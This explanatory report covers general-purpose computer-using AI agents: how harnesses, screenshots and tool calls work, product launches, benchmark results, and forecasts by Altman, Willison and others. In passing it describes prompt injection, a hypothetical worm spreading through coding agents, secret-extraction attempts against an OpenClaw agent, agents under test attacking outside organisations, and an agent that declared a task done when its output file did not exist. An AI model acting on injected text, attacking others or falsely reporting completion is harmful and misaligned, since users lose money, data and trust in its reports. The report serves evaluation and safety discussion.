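# General-purpose AI agents that use a computer and the internet: do they work, and can they be relied on?

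## What a general-purpose computer-using agent is

A general-purpose computer-using agent is software that takes a request in ordinary words and carries it out on a computer. It opens web pages, reads and writes files, works in applications and acts through its user's online accounts. It is built around a language model, a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to produce more text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on the same kind of model. A chatbot can draft an email or explain how to claim a refund, but an agent can also send the email and file the claim.

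OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have released agents of this kind since late 2024. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) cites Meta's figure that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up its agent, Muse, within six weeks of its launch. That figure doesn't show how many of them would trust the agent with something like a bank account.

### One errand, step by step

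Suppose a user types, "Find me a dentist's appointment next week that fits my calendar, book it, and tell my colleague Priya when I'll be away."

The model can't do any of this alone, since it only produces text. Developers run it through a second program, the harness, which is connected to the calendar, the browser and the email account. The harness sends the model the request and a list of tools. A tool is an action that the harness performs when the model's output calls for it, such as reading the calendar, opening a page or clicking a point on the screen.

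The model's first output is a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and fills in the details. Here it might ask for the calendar from Monday to Friday. The harness runs the call and adds the result to the text the model works from. The calendar shows that Tuesday afternoon and Thursday morning are free. The model's next call opens the dentist's website, and the harness adds that page to the text too. Thursday is full, so the next call selects Tuesday at three. The agent fills in the form, pauses for the user to approve the booking (a confirmation), submits it, and emails Priya. The loop ends when the model produces an ordinary reply with no tool call.

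OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes the same cycle as perception, reasoning and action, repeated until the task looks complete or the agent needs something from the user. Some steps can bypass the screen. In an example from OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), the agent can read a calendar through an API, a channel by which one program requests data from another, and keep its visual browser for sites designed for people. A harness can be simple. In *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability* (2024), the programmer Simon Willison described an early one that sent screenshots of a desktop to the model, received commands back, and used a small existing utility to move the mouse.

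Willison's working definition in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025) is that a large language model (LLM) agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The goal gives the loop a stopping point. Willison considered adding "set by a user" but decided against it, because one model can set the goal for another, which then works as a sub-agent. The definition also doesn't need to mention memory separately, because earlier tool calls and their results stay in the conversation and serve as the agent's short-term memory. Longer-term memory requires extra tools.

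Many people define "agent" differently. Willison once gathered 211 definitions on Twitter, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, favours "AI systems that can do work for you independently". Altman's definition is awkward for judging agents because it describes the result the customer hopes to get. A system that books the wrong day hasn't done the work, so it's unclear whether it would count as an agent. Under Willison's definition, it is an agent that failed.

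An agent is a model plus a harness, so any score reflects both. In November 2026, Koc and colleagues ran twelve models in five harnesses on ShellBench, a benchmark they built from 100 everyday requests (a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing systems). Among the eleven models that ran in every harness, the choice of model accounted for 95.7% of the variation in scores and the choice of harness for 0.36%. The gap is this wide partly because the set included weak models. Among the five best models, the choice of harness accounted for 16.5%, and one model, Muse Wonder Full, scored 9.2 percentage points below its own average in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness. These agents worked through typed commands and APIs, so the result may not apply to agents that use a screen and mouse.

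### Scripts and coding agents

Offices have used scripts to automate clicking and typing for decades. A script for booking a dentist appointment would list the exact steps, such as which address to open, which button to press and what name to type. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, distinguishes agents by their ability to look up what they need and finish a task without step-by-step instructions. If the clinic redesigns its booking page, the script breaks, but an agent has a fair chance of still booking the appointment.

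A script with fixed steps has the advantage of doing the same thing on every run, as long as the website stays the same. An agent works out its steps afresh each time, so its flexibility comes with some variability. OpenAI notes that ChatGPT agent can tackle the same task in different ways on different runs.

Coding agents are much closer to general-purpose agents. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex run the same loop, with tools for editing and running programs. Willison, in *111 posts tagged "ai-agents"*, calls Codex "really a general agent harness disguised as a tool for programmers", and notes that Anthropic rebranded Claude Code as Cowork to cover general office work. The two kinds of agent differ mainly in the work they do, since their software is nearly the same. Programmers write tests, which are small programs that run the new code and check whether it behaves correctly. A coding agent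 can run the tests, read the failures and try again before anyone sees the result. If the code is still bad, the programmer deletes it.

Booking a dentist appointment has no equivalent of a code test. The booking site returns a confirmation even if the appointment clashes with a school pickup that the user mentioned only in an email. Only ten of the 100 tasks in ShellBench rely on code tests for grading. For the other ninety, Koc and colleagues had a language model work through a checklist, and its verdicts on a sample of individual checklist items matched the human consensus 89.9% of the time. That is decent agreement, but far less certain than the result of running a test. Success at programming is therefore weak evidence that an agent can handle errands, even with the same model and harness.

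### From computer use to Muse

Anthropic released the first product of this kind on October 22, 2024. The feature, announced in *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), let developers direct a model to look at a screen, move the cursor, click and type. Anthropic had previously built specific tools for individual tasks, but was now teaching the model general computer skills. It described the feature as experimental and error-prone. On OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks on real desktop systems, the model scored 14.9% working from screenshots alone, while the next-best system scored 7.8%.

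OpenAI also released an agent, Operator, on January 23, 2025, to US subscribers to its Pro plan. Operator ran its own browser, asked the user to take over for logins and payment details, and sought approval before it submitted an order or sent an email. The model behind it scored 38.1% on OSWorld, where people score 72.4%. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) listed managing calendars as a weakness, so Operator might have failed at the dentist errand. On July 17, 2025, the company merged Operator into ChatGPT agent, which added a terminal (a window for typed commands), a text-only browser and connections to services such as Gmail. OpenAI listed finding specialists and scheduling appointments among the new agent's uses.

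Peter Steinberger, an independent programmer, took the next step with OpenClaw, making the first entry in its code on November 25, 2025. In its first months he renamed it twice, from Clawdbot to Moltbot to OpenClaw. It is open source, so anyone can inspect and modify it. It generally runs on the owner's own machine, takes orders through a messaging app, and has tools for files, typed commands, web search and a browser. By mid-February 2026, Willison reports, 600 people had contributed and 196,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had starred it. Steinberger then joined OpenAI and announced plans to hand the project to a foundation.

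OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, one of two large launches that month. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims that the model leads in computer use, and gives online forms and calendars as examples. The model's score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 can't be meaningfully compared with the human score of 72.4%, which comes from an older, different test. OpenAI also used only a subset of OSWorld 2.0 that runs offline, and the score includes credit for unfinished tasks. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) noted that AI computer use was still not a mainstream part of most people's work.

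Meta launched Muse five days later, for adults in the United States. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), each user's agent gets its own computer in the cloud, and a second agent called Sentinel must approve anything that Muse sends to the internet. Google followed in November with an agent that works on the user's own files and desktop applications. According to *Let Gemini tackle repetitive chores on your Mac*, it runs in a separate window, so the user can keep using the cursor.

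Operator, ChatGPT agent, Muse and Gemini on the Mac all ask for the user's approval before certain actions. Companies have several reasons to include this step, such as reassuring nervous customers. Still, their claims about what the agents can do don't seem to mean that users can leave them unsupervised.

### Three questions and their scores

"Do agents work?" combines three separate questions: whether an agent can do the task at all, whether it succeeds every time, and whether users can safely give it access to their accounts, money and private data.

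A small table of trials that OpenAI published with its January 2025 model shows that an agent can be capable of a task without doing it reliably. The agent created a shopping list in the task manager Todoist in all ten attempts, but found a townhouse on the property site Redfin within a budget and with an energy-efficient design in only three of ten. A user who tried the townhouse search once would probably have concluded that the agent couldn't do it. Success in a search for a London concert hall rose from three attempts in ten to eight when the request specified the hours and where to look for the site's filters.

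An agent can complete a task correctly on every run and still be unsafe. One ShellBench task asks for a clinic appointment, and a private calendar entry helps the agent choose the slot. Mentioning that entry in the reply breaks a safety rule. In the dentist errand, the agent could book the right time on every run and still tell Priya why Thursday was no good. Koc and colleagues counted 26,151 attempts that met every correctness requirement, and 2,589 of them, about one in ten, still failed a safety requirement. The count is rough, since some of their safety items partly measure whether an answer is complete. It also leaves out most of what can go wrong when somebody attacks the agent, for instance through prompt injection, where the agent treats text in a web page or message as an instruction.

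A strict score counts only the tasks an agent completes in full, while a partial score gives credit for each step it gets right. The two can differ widely. In another ShellBench task, the agent must choose a restaurant from conflicting records, and its answer has to meet nine criteria. Of 531 attempts, 522 chose the right venue but only 152 met all nine criteria, for a strict score of 28.6%. Most of the rest (331) failed only because the answer didn't name the files behind the decision. Many diners would forgive that, so the strict score looks harsh here. A partial score would be too generous to an agent that finds a dentist appointment and fills in the form but never submits it, because it has done most of the steps without booking the appointment.

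Repeated attempts call for three more measures. Suppose an agent tries each of four errands three times.

| Errand | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book the dentist | success | success | success |
| Return a parcel | success | failure | success |
| Rebook a flight | failure | success | failure |
| Dispute a bill | failure | failure | failure |

Pass@1 is the share of single attempts that succeed, here 6 of 12, or 50%. Pass@k is the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. With k = 3, every task except the disputed bill qualifies, so pass@3 is 75%. Pass^k is the share of tasks on which all k attempts succeed. Only the dentist task qualifies, so the same twelve attempts give a pass^3 of 25%.

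Pass@k suits work where someone can discard the bad attempts. A programmer can run an agent three times, keep the code that passes the tests, and lose only time. But three attempts to book a dentist appointment and email Priya may leave three bookings and send her three emails. For tasks that change something in the world, pass^k is much closer to what people mean by relying on an agent.

If every task had the same chance p of success on each try, and the tries were independent, pass@k would equal 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k would equal p^k. GPT-6 Astra's pass@1 on ShellBench was 62.5%, so its pass@3 would be about 95% and its pass^3 about 24%. Koc and colleagues measured 75.1% and 48.8%, which means the failures were concentrated in particular tasks. Averaged over harnesses and settings, Astra passed about half the tasks on all three tries, failed about a quarter on all three, and had mixed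 results on the rest.

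## What Altman, Willison and others predicted

Many of the best-known forecasts about computer-using agents date from January 2025. At the time, Anthropic's computer use feature was less than three months old and OpenAI hadn't yet released Operator, so the forecasters had little evidence beyond demos. They also meant different things by "agent", which makes it harder to tell who was right.

### January 2025

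The most famous forecast comes from *Reflections*, an essay by Altman (2025) about OpenAI's past and future. He wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" during 2025 and "materially change" what companies produce. He hedged with "We believe" and with "may", which applies to both predictions. He also predicted only "the first" agents, so a few at a few companies would be enough. He was much bolder in the previous sentence, where he said OpenAI was confident that it knew how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a machine that can do any intellectual work a person can.

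The "may" in Altman's prediction soon disappeared. VentureBeat's *OpenAI begins 2025 with massive hype for AGI superintelligence* (2025) quoted his sentence in full, but under a subheading that read agents "will join the workforce this year". Critics looking back a year later mostly judged something close to that stronger version.

On a podcast the same week, Altman imagined agents eventually doing work that would normally take a whole organisation many years (Dyos, 2025, *Sam Altman says the kid he’s expecting soon will never be smarter*). He gave no date. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, was meanwhile calling agents "the new digital workforce". Nvidia sells the chips that agents run on, so his enthusiasm is weak evidence.

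Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, promised consumers that 2025 would be the year ChatGPT went from being very smart to doing things for them in the real world, such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms. The computer scientist Cal Newport recounts this in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* (2026). Weil did not hedge his prediction with "may", and anyone with a ChatGPT account could check it.

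In the same week as Altman's essay, Willison spoke to The Washington Post about computer-using agents, with Anthropic's demo as the example. He called their potential amazing, provided one ignored safety, security and privacy. He said language models are "inherently gullible", meaning that they tend to believe what they read, even when the writer is trying to cheat the user. "How do you unleash that on regular human beings without enormous problems coming up?" he asked. He reposted the remarks under the story's headline, *AI’s next leap requires intimate access to your digital life* (2025).

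On January 10, Willison published a blog post expanding on what he had said on the technology podcast Oxide and Friends. He headed his one-year prediction "Agents fail to happen, again". He expected a lot of excitement about agents, then disappointment for most of the people excited, and a lot of lost money. Because people used "agent" so loosely, he picked the meaning he felt safest betting against, an assistant that goes out into the world and acts semi-autonomously for its user. He called this the "travel agent" definition, since everyone who described such an assistant seemed to start with flights and hotels.

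Willison gave two reasons for betting against agents. He thought models were too unreliable to make decisions such as how to spend someone's money, and that this explained why agents hadn't already taken off. He considered gullibility the more serious problem. An assistant with a credit card might buy from the first website that claimed to have the best bargains. He said he would be very surprised if any model released in the next twelve months improved enough to make agents work.

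Willison exempted coding assistants and research assistants, because he had seen both work. For instance, he had asked Google's Deep Research to find other large brown pelican roosts on the west coast of North America. It drafted a plan, consulted dozens of websites and found a survey of the ten biggest roosts that ranked his local harbour second. A research assistant can also be misled, but in this case the result would have been a wrong belief about pelicans. Willison also warned that he had almost no confidence in his ability to predict the future.

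In mid-January, the scientist and author Gary Marcus (2025), a longstanding critic of language models, predicted that everyone would eventually have agents, which would do a huge fraction of human knowledge work and be worth trillions. But he ruled this out through 2027, and thought it unlikely for the rest of the decade, except in narrow uses. For 2025 he expected only unreliable demos.

Marcus's reasons differ from Willison's. He argued that reliable agents need common sense, sound reasoning, a firm grasp of reality and some ability to infer what the user wants. Generative AI had repeatedly struggled with these, he said, and nobody had a principled way to stop it from making things up. On this view an agent would fail at scheduling even if no website tried to deceive it, and correcting those failures would not solve the gullibility problem Willison described.

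### Useful to firms, or safe to release?

Altman's and Willison's forecasts could both come true, though they sound opposed. An insurer could run an agent on its claims forms, in an account that can't send money or email, and have staff check the results. If it then handled twice as many claims, the agent would have materially changed the insurer's output, as Altman said agents might. It could still be reckless to give the insurer's customers the same agent with access to their inboxes and credit cards.

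Both predictions could also be wrong. An agent might be safe for the public to use but too slow to make any difference to a company. Altman's prediction depends on whether agents are useful at work and Willison's on whether someone can trick them, so evidence about one doesn't settle the other.

Willison and Weil disagreed directly, both using the example of booking hotels for ordinary people. Weil said ChatGPT would soon do this, while Willison said agents wouldn't manage it within the year.

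In *Reflections*, Altman argued that the best way to make an AI system safe is to release it gradually, so that society has time to adapt and developers can learn from experience. This is reasonable for errors that show up early and do little damage, such as an agent often picking the wrong date on a booking form, because users will complain and OpenAI can fix the problem. It is less convincing for deliberate attacks, because an attacker can wait until millions of people have connected their accounts. A crucial issue between Altman and Willison is therefore whether the early failures of an agent that can be tricked would be small enough to learn from.

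### Looking back on 2025

In January 2026, Newport looked back at the predictions of Altman and Weil, and at one from Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, who had promised a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions. "None of that ended up happening", Newport wrote. Coding agents had become impressive, but nothing comparable had arrived for other kinds of work. ChatGPT agent fell far short of taking over major parts of people's jobs, and in one case spent fourteen minutes trying and failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a property website.

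The drop-down menu is a good example of how agents fail, but one anecdote can't show how often they fail. Newport's case against Weil is fairly strong anyway, because Weil promised a change that consumers would have noticed. His case against Altman is weaker, because he quotes Altman's "may" and then treats the sentence as a bold prediction that failed.

He also seems to have the timing of coding agents wrong. He describes Claude Code and Codex as having become adept in "previous years", which places their progress before 2025. Willison's review of the year, *2025: The year in LLMs*, dates the release of Claude Code to February 2025 and reports that all the major labs released command-line coding agents that year. The timing matters because coding agents are the best evidence for Altman's prediction, which was about companies' output and so covers software companies. By December 2, 2025,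 Claude Code was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to Anthropic figures that Willison cites.

Newport also quotes Marcus, who told him that AI companies were "building clumsy tools on top of clumsy tools" and that language models would never deliver what the industry had promised. Newport says that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, implicitly agreed. Karpathy had complained of "overpredictions" and suggested that "the Decade of the Agent" was a more accurate label than the year of the agent. His criticism is milder than Marcus's, because it implies that people can build agents eventually and doesn't imply that the underlying technology is a dead end. Newport himself concluded that nobody yet knew how to build the promised digital employees, and that people should stop reacting to predictions and look at what AI can do now.

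On December 31, 2025, Willison judged his own forecast half right. The magic assistant that does anything its user asks hadn't appeared. But agents, defined as language models that do useful work through tool calls over several steps, had arrived, and he found them extraordinarily useful for coding and search.

This is a strict way to mark the original forecast. Willison had bet against the travel agent and explicitly exempted coding and research assistants. Those assistants count against his forecast under the broader definition, but he adopted that only in September 2025. Judged by what he wrote in January, he was rather more than half right. He seems to have underestimated the scale, though. He came to regard the release of Claude Code as the most important event of the year, and admitted he hadn't expected a command-line tool to earn anything like that much.

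Within a week, Willison (2026) was harsher, writing of his earlier appearance on the podcast in *Oxide and Friends Predictions 2026, today at 4pm PT*, "With hindsight I did very badly." The remark covers all his predictions, which included a Pulitzer Prize for AI-assisted reporting and new privacy laws, so it is weak evidence about agents in particular.

By the end of 2025, Willison had tried several agents that work inside a web browser, always under close supervision. He found them slow, and they often missed the buttons they were trying to click, but they were handy for some jobs. He was still uneasy about their safety "in the hands of people who are less paranoid than I am".

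### Forecasts made in 2026

Willison's next one-year forecasts, in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends* (Willison, 2026), were about code. He expected it to become undeniable that language models write good code. He was by then writing less than a tenth of his code by hand, a change he attributed to two models released in November and December 2025. He thought that within six years nobody would have a job that consisted only of typing code.

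Two of Willison's forecasts were about security. He predicted that 2026 would be the year "we're going to solve sandboxing". A sandbox is a sealed-off environment that keeps a program from reaching the rest of the computer, limiting the harm that malicious or faulty software can do. Willison thought the necessary technology already existed and only needed to be made easy to use.

He also predicted a "Challenger disaster" for the security of coding agents. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 because of a faulty seal. Engineers had known about the fault for years, but each successful launch made it seem less urgent. Willison took the comparison from the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who argues that people are getting used to running AI systems unsafely because nothing terrible has happened yet. Willison included himself, because he let coding agents run with almost unlimited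 access to his computer and felt a bit safer each time nothing went wrong. In the worst case he imagined, a worm would spread by prompt injection, infect programmers' computers and add itself to the software packages they publish.

Rehberger's argument also challenges Altman's case for gradual release. If the first million users have no trouble, developers may conclude that the system is safe when they have only been lucky.

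But Willison's record on this subject gives some reason for doubt. He admitted that every six months he predicts a headline-grabbing prompt injection attack, and that it keeps failing to happen. One possible explanation is that attackers haven't tried very hard, in which case the danger is still there. Another is that the attacks are harder to carry out than he believes.

During 2026 Willison moved partly towards the second explanation. On June 26, after thousands of people had tried and failed to extract a secret from an OpenClaw agent, he wrote that the AI companies' efforts to train models against such attacks appeared to be working. He still advised against using an agent anywhere that a successful attack could do irreversible damage. On August 8, after Anthropic had published strong results for its own defences, he said that he would "dearly like to be proved wrong" about the disaster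 by the end of the year, but wanted more independent confirmation first. By then agents under test had already attacked outside organisations, but he evidently didn't count those incidents as the disaster. The sandboxing forecast also seemed not to have come true by late August, because he was still endorsing Rehberger's advice to put unattended coding agents in a sandbox, which people wouldn't need if sandboxing were routine.

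Willison's enthusiasm for coding agents kept growing. In *An AI state of the union*, an April 2026 interview with Lenny's Newsletter, he explained why he thought November 2025 had changed software engineering forever. He had earlier predicted that someone would build a web browser mainly with AI by 2029. After one programmer and one agent produced a basic working browser in three days, he raised the forecast to a browser good enough for everyday public use. In November 2026 he described building most of a new mapping tool with a single prompt.

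When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the model could work through spreadsheets, forms and web pages, often at superhuman speed. Forlini reports that Brockman considers computer use a possible start to the "AGI era". Brockman said it was "not unreasonable" to feel that this era had begun, and reasonable to call Astra the first AGI model.

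This has some merit, because a great deal of office work goes through software designed for people, and a model that can operate any program could do far more jobs than one that needs a special connection to each. But working quickly doesn't mean getting the task right, and the demonstration OpenAI showed reporters was a staged video. Filling in forms quickly is also far short of AGI, which OpenAI once defined as a system that can do all economically valuable work at least as well as people.

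Brockman also revised his earlier forecast that AGI would arrive in one big moment, and now thought it had come in bits and pieces. He may be right, but the revised claim is harder to check because a gradual arrival has no obvious starting point.

### What would prove them right or wrong

Most of these forecasts need to be more precise before they can be tested. The table gives each one a deadline and lists what would count for and against it. Where a forecaster left a term vague, the table uses one reasonable reading of it.

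| Forecast | Deadline | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman: agents change companies' output | End of 2025 | Some companies produced measurably more or better work because of agents | Companies used agents, but their output stayed the same |
| Weil: ChatGPT does things in the real world | End of 2025 | Ordinary users regularly left forms and hotel bookings to it | Users had to finish or redo most of these errands |
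| Willison: the "travel agent" fails | January 2026 | The best agents still botched purchases or fell for dishonest sites | An agent shopped reliably, even on sites designed to fool it |
| Marcus: agents work only in narrow uses | End of 2027, probably 2030 | Agents are reliable at a few jobs, such as coding, and erratic elsewhere | One agent reliably handles a wide range of errands |
| Karpathy: the decade of the agent | About 2035 | Agents improve steadily and can do an employee's job by the mid-2030s | They can do it within a few years, or still can't by 2035 |
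| Willison: sandboxing solved | End of 2026 | Ordinary tools confine unfamiliar code by default | Users still have to set up the protection themselves |
| Willison: a "Challenger disaster" | End of 2026 | An attack through coding agents causes serious, widely reported harm | The deadline passes without one |
| Brockman: Astra opens the AGI era | September 2026 | Astra matches people across nearly all valuable work | Whole categories of work remain beyond it |

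The table leaves out Altman's statement that agents "may" change companies' output in 2025, because no outcome could refute a claim that something may happen. It's still fair to ask whether agents did change output that year.

Claude Code's revenue shows that customers were willing to pay for it, but not that it changed their output. To show that, someone would have to compare what similar teams produced with and without it, counting finished products rather than lines of code. Altman also didn't say how large a change he meant by "materially."

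Tests of the AI travel agent have to include dishonest websites. Successfully booking a thousand hotel rooms on honest sites would address Willison's doubts about the agent's reliability, but not about its gullibility. It also matters who is using the agent. Willison supervises his browser agents closely, so his good experiences are weak evidence of how they would work for "regular human beings".

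Willison's question to The Washington Post had no deadline, but Meta has since released Muse to adults across the United States, which is close to an experiment. If he was right, a noticeable share of those users should lose money or private data because their agent acted on untrustworthy information. The fair comparison is with people who run the same errands themselves, since they fall for scams too.

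The "Challenger disaster" prediction needs a firm deadline more than the others do. If such an attack has any real chance of happening, someone who predicts one every six months will eventually be right. Each prediction should therefore count separately, including the misses. Willison's current one expires at the end of 2026.

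## How an agent reads a screen and acts on it

Suppose a clinic's booking form is open in the browser and the agent has to press "Book". It can find the button in a picture of the screen or in the text that makes up the page, or it can send a command that makes the booking without using the page.

### Three routes to the same button

An agent can operate a program through its screen, as a person does. The harness takes a screenshot and sends it to the model, which outputs an action such as a left click 940 pixels from the left edge and 610 from the top. In principle this works with any program that has a window, including old ones not designed for automation. It fails when the model gets the button's position wrong or when the screen changes before the click.

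The page-structure route gives the model text instead of a picture. A web page is written in HTML, a text format that lists its headings, fields and buttons. Browsers also produce an accessibility tree, a simpler outline that screen-reading software uses to describe the page to blind people. The button might appear there as item 14, labelled "Book", and the model only has to output "click 14". Longer pages use more tokens (the small pieces of text or image that a model processes and developers pay for), so a crowded shopping page costs more to process than a short form. This route fails when the outline leaves things out. For example, if a theatre's website draws its seat map as a single image, the text may contain no seats to click. Many agents therefore receive both the screenshot and the text.

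On the command route, the agent skips the page. If the clinic has an API, the agent can send the date, time and patient's name in one message and receive a reply confirming the booking. On the user's own computer, it can type commands or write a short program. This route suits the model well because it only has to read and write text. But there may be no command for the job, or the command may do something slightly different from the button on the page.

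Commands usually reduce the number of steps an agent takes, but they don't always reduce the cost. *MacAgentBench* (Fu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured both on a set of Mac tasks. Using the screen alone, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 27.1 steps and $0.98 per task. In OpenClaw, which adds commands, it averaged 8.6 steps but cost $1.35, because it processed 263,000 input tokens per task instead of 177,000. One likely reason for the extra input is that OpenClaw gives the model very long instructions describing dozens of tools. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the cost per task fell from $0.49 with the screen alone to $0.27 in OpenClaw.

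Commands are also faster. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) timed both methods on the same 440 desktop tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 averaged 456 seconds per task using the screen and 254 using commands. Screen work is getting faster, though. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra, with an updated harness, finishes tasks from the web benchmark Mind2Web 1.9 times as fast as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

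### Filling in a form, click by click

Suppose an agent that works from screenshots has to enter a name, a phone number and a date in a form. The harness captures the 1,920-by-1,080-pixel screen and halves the image's width and height to save tokens. The model receives this image with the user's request and a record of the earlier steps. It writes a short note, for example that the form is open and the name field is empty, and then chooses to click that field.

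The model now has to turn "the name field" into a position, a step called grounding. In the smaller picture, the field runs from 350 to 550 pixels across and from 206 to 224 down, so the model outputs its centre, (450, 215). The harness doubles both numbers and clicks at (900, 430) on the real screen. A text cursor appears in the field. After a new screenshot, the model outputs the name for the harness to type, and another screenshot shows whether the name is in the field. The agent does the same for the other fields, presses "Book" and looks for a confirmation.

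The simplest error is clicking the wrong target. In MacAgentBench, Claude Opus 4.6 once double-clicked the wrong thumbnail and started a presentation in "Basic White" when the task called for "Basic Black". Small controls cause more trouble. GPT-5.4 needed five attempts, a few pixels apart, to flip one switch in Apple's Reminders.

A cookie pop-up can cover the form, so a click aimed at the name field lands on the pop-up instead. A click can also miss because the model may take several seconds to choose an action, and in that time the page can finish loading and push the form further down. Fu and colleagues told the models to pause for half a second between actions when planning several at once, which helps when the computer is slow but not when a page takes three seconds to finish loading.

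A field can also reject input silently. A phone number field might drop the plus sign, or stop receiving keystrokes halfway through. GPT-5.4 once produced the table title "Tabatable 111le 1" because it hadn't selected all of the old text before typing the new text. An agent can usually fix such errors if it examines the next screenshot and tries something else. But Claude Opus 4.6 clicked the same spot in Reminders more than ten times, even though it had noted in its output that the clicks weren't working.

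The last check is easy to skip. In one of Zhou and colleagues' tasks, an agent had to add three labels to an audio recording and export them as a text file. It created the labels, went through the export window and declared the task done, but the file didn't exist. A booking agent that stops after pressing "Book" could make the same mistake if the clinic's site required another confirmation.

Logins and CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to keep automated programs out, differ from other obstacles because site owners put them there deliberately. The safest response is for the agent to hand control back to the user, as OpenAI's Operator did for logins. Benchmarks can make these obstacles look easier than they are. For example, Fu and colleagues included the computer's password in the instructions for the screen-only agents.

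### How accurate the clicks are

ScreenSpot-Pro is a widely used test of grounding. It has 1,581 samples from 23 applications, according to *Learning from Reliable Negatives* (2026), and focuses on professional software for work such as engineering design and video production. For each sample, a model receives a screenshot and an instruction and must give a point inside the right target.

Scores have risen quickly. In October 2025, *GUI-Spotlight* (2025) reported 52.8% for a small specialised model. In September 2026, OpenAI listed 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra, 87.3% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, all without extra tools. The systems differ greatly in size, so the rise isn't all due to better training methods, and the Astra figure comes from the company that sells the model. Still, the best models can now usually click the right tiny icon in professional software.

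Many models have more trouble locating icons than text. Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model, found only 14.1% of the icons in computer-aided design programs, though *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026) raised this to 40.6% with a method that picks out areas for a closer look. Models also write coordinates as ordinary text, with no reference marks on the picture to measure from. *Improving GUI Grounding with Explicit Position-to-Coordinate Mapping* reports that this lowers accuracy on unfamiliar screen resolutions, and that adding markers that work like the gridlines on a map improves it.

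Many systems choose where to click in two steps. The model picks a point on the full screenshot, the harness crops a region around it half as wide and half as high as the screenshot, and the model picks again from the enlarged crop. In *GroundCascade*, Phoulady and Ahmady Phoulady (2026) found that the second step corrected 184 of one model's wrong answers on ScreenSpot-Pro and made 42 right answers wrong, raising accuracy from 73.7% to 82.7%. Zooming in can cause errors because it may cut off the toolbar or panel that shows which of several similar icons is the right one.

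Their own system treats disagreement between the two answers as a warning. If the two points differ by no more than 1% of the screen's width and height (about 19 pixels across and 11 down on the clinic's page), it accepts the second one. Otherwise it consults another model. The system scored 85.3%, the highest on the official leaderboard in November 2026, although OpenAI reports a higher score for Astra, which isn't on that leaderboard. The second answer was wrong 40.3% of the time when the two disagreed and 9.8% of the time when they agreed.

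An agent also has to recognise when its target isn't on the screen, for instance when a pop-up has covered it. Another grounding benchmark, OSWorld-G, has 54 such cases among its 564, but Phoulady and Ahmady Phoulady left these out of their test. Their system scored 88.4% on the rest, which doesn't show whether it would notice a missing button.

### Training a model to use a computer

Developers usually start with a model that can already interpret images and train it on demonstrations, each of which pairs a screenshot and an instruction with the correct point on the screen or the correct action. Training can take a lot of data, and *GUI-Spotlight* cites rival models trained on almost ten million examples. Microsoft trained its Phi-Ground model mainly on varied descriptions of things on a screen, and it scored 55% on the ScreenSpot-Pro benchmark.

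Demonstrations are less good at teaching a model to recover from mistakes. A person who fills in a form correctly never shows the model what to do after clicking the wrong field. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a program scores them, and training makes the actions from successful attempts more likely. *GUI-Spotlight* used this method with only 18,500 examples. That number somewhat understates the training involved, because the best result started from a model that others had already trained for computer use. When training started from a general-purpose model, the score rose from 26.8% to 38.7%.

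Training an agent on whole tasks requires simulated software that developers can reset thousands of times and an automatic check of the result. MacAgentBench uses this kind of setup, though for testing rather than training. It starts a fresh virtual Mac in about 30 seconds, compared with 15 minutes for an earlier Mac benchmark, and a script inspects the files and settings at the end. Such a check gives full marks for the right final state, however the agent reached it. Training with this kind of check therefore doesn't favour clicking buttons over typing commands unless the developers forbid or penalise the commands.

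### MacAgentBench

Fu and colleagues built MacAgentBench from 676 tasks in 25 applications on macOS, Apple's computer operating system. To get the 676, they prepared 169 tasks, partly from an earlier benchmark, and made four versions of each with different wording and details. One task is to create a reminder called "Dentist follow-up" for 9:30 on April 15. A harder one is to look up the Mac's software version, find its release year on the web and set a reminder for that year. An agent gets at most 50 steps per task.

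The tasks ran in three harnesses. The simplest has only screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. AgentS3 adds commands and code, and divides the work among components that plan, write code, review progress and locate things on the screen. OpenClaw also has commands, plus a library of 53 ready-made recipes, which its developers call skills. Each is a text file that explains how to do a particular kind of job. The reminders recipe, for instance, covers a command that adds an entry without opening the app.

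The table shows the share of tasks that three leading models completed in full on a single attempt. The last two columns leave out tasks where it was unclear whether a recipe applied.

| Model | Harness | All tasks | With a recipe | Without a recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Screen only | 39.2% | 55.9% | 16.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | AgentS3 | 66.9% | 84.3% | 48.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | OpenClaw | 73.7% | 89.4% | 45.6% |
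| GPT-5.4 | Screen only | 58.4% | 67.6% | 45.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | AgentS3 | 58.9% | 72.6% | 41.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenClaw | 60.7% | 77.9% | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Screen only | 34.2% | 50.5% | 13.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | AgentS3 | 54.3% | 70.2% | 37.5% |
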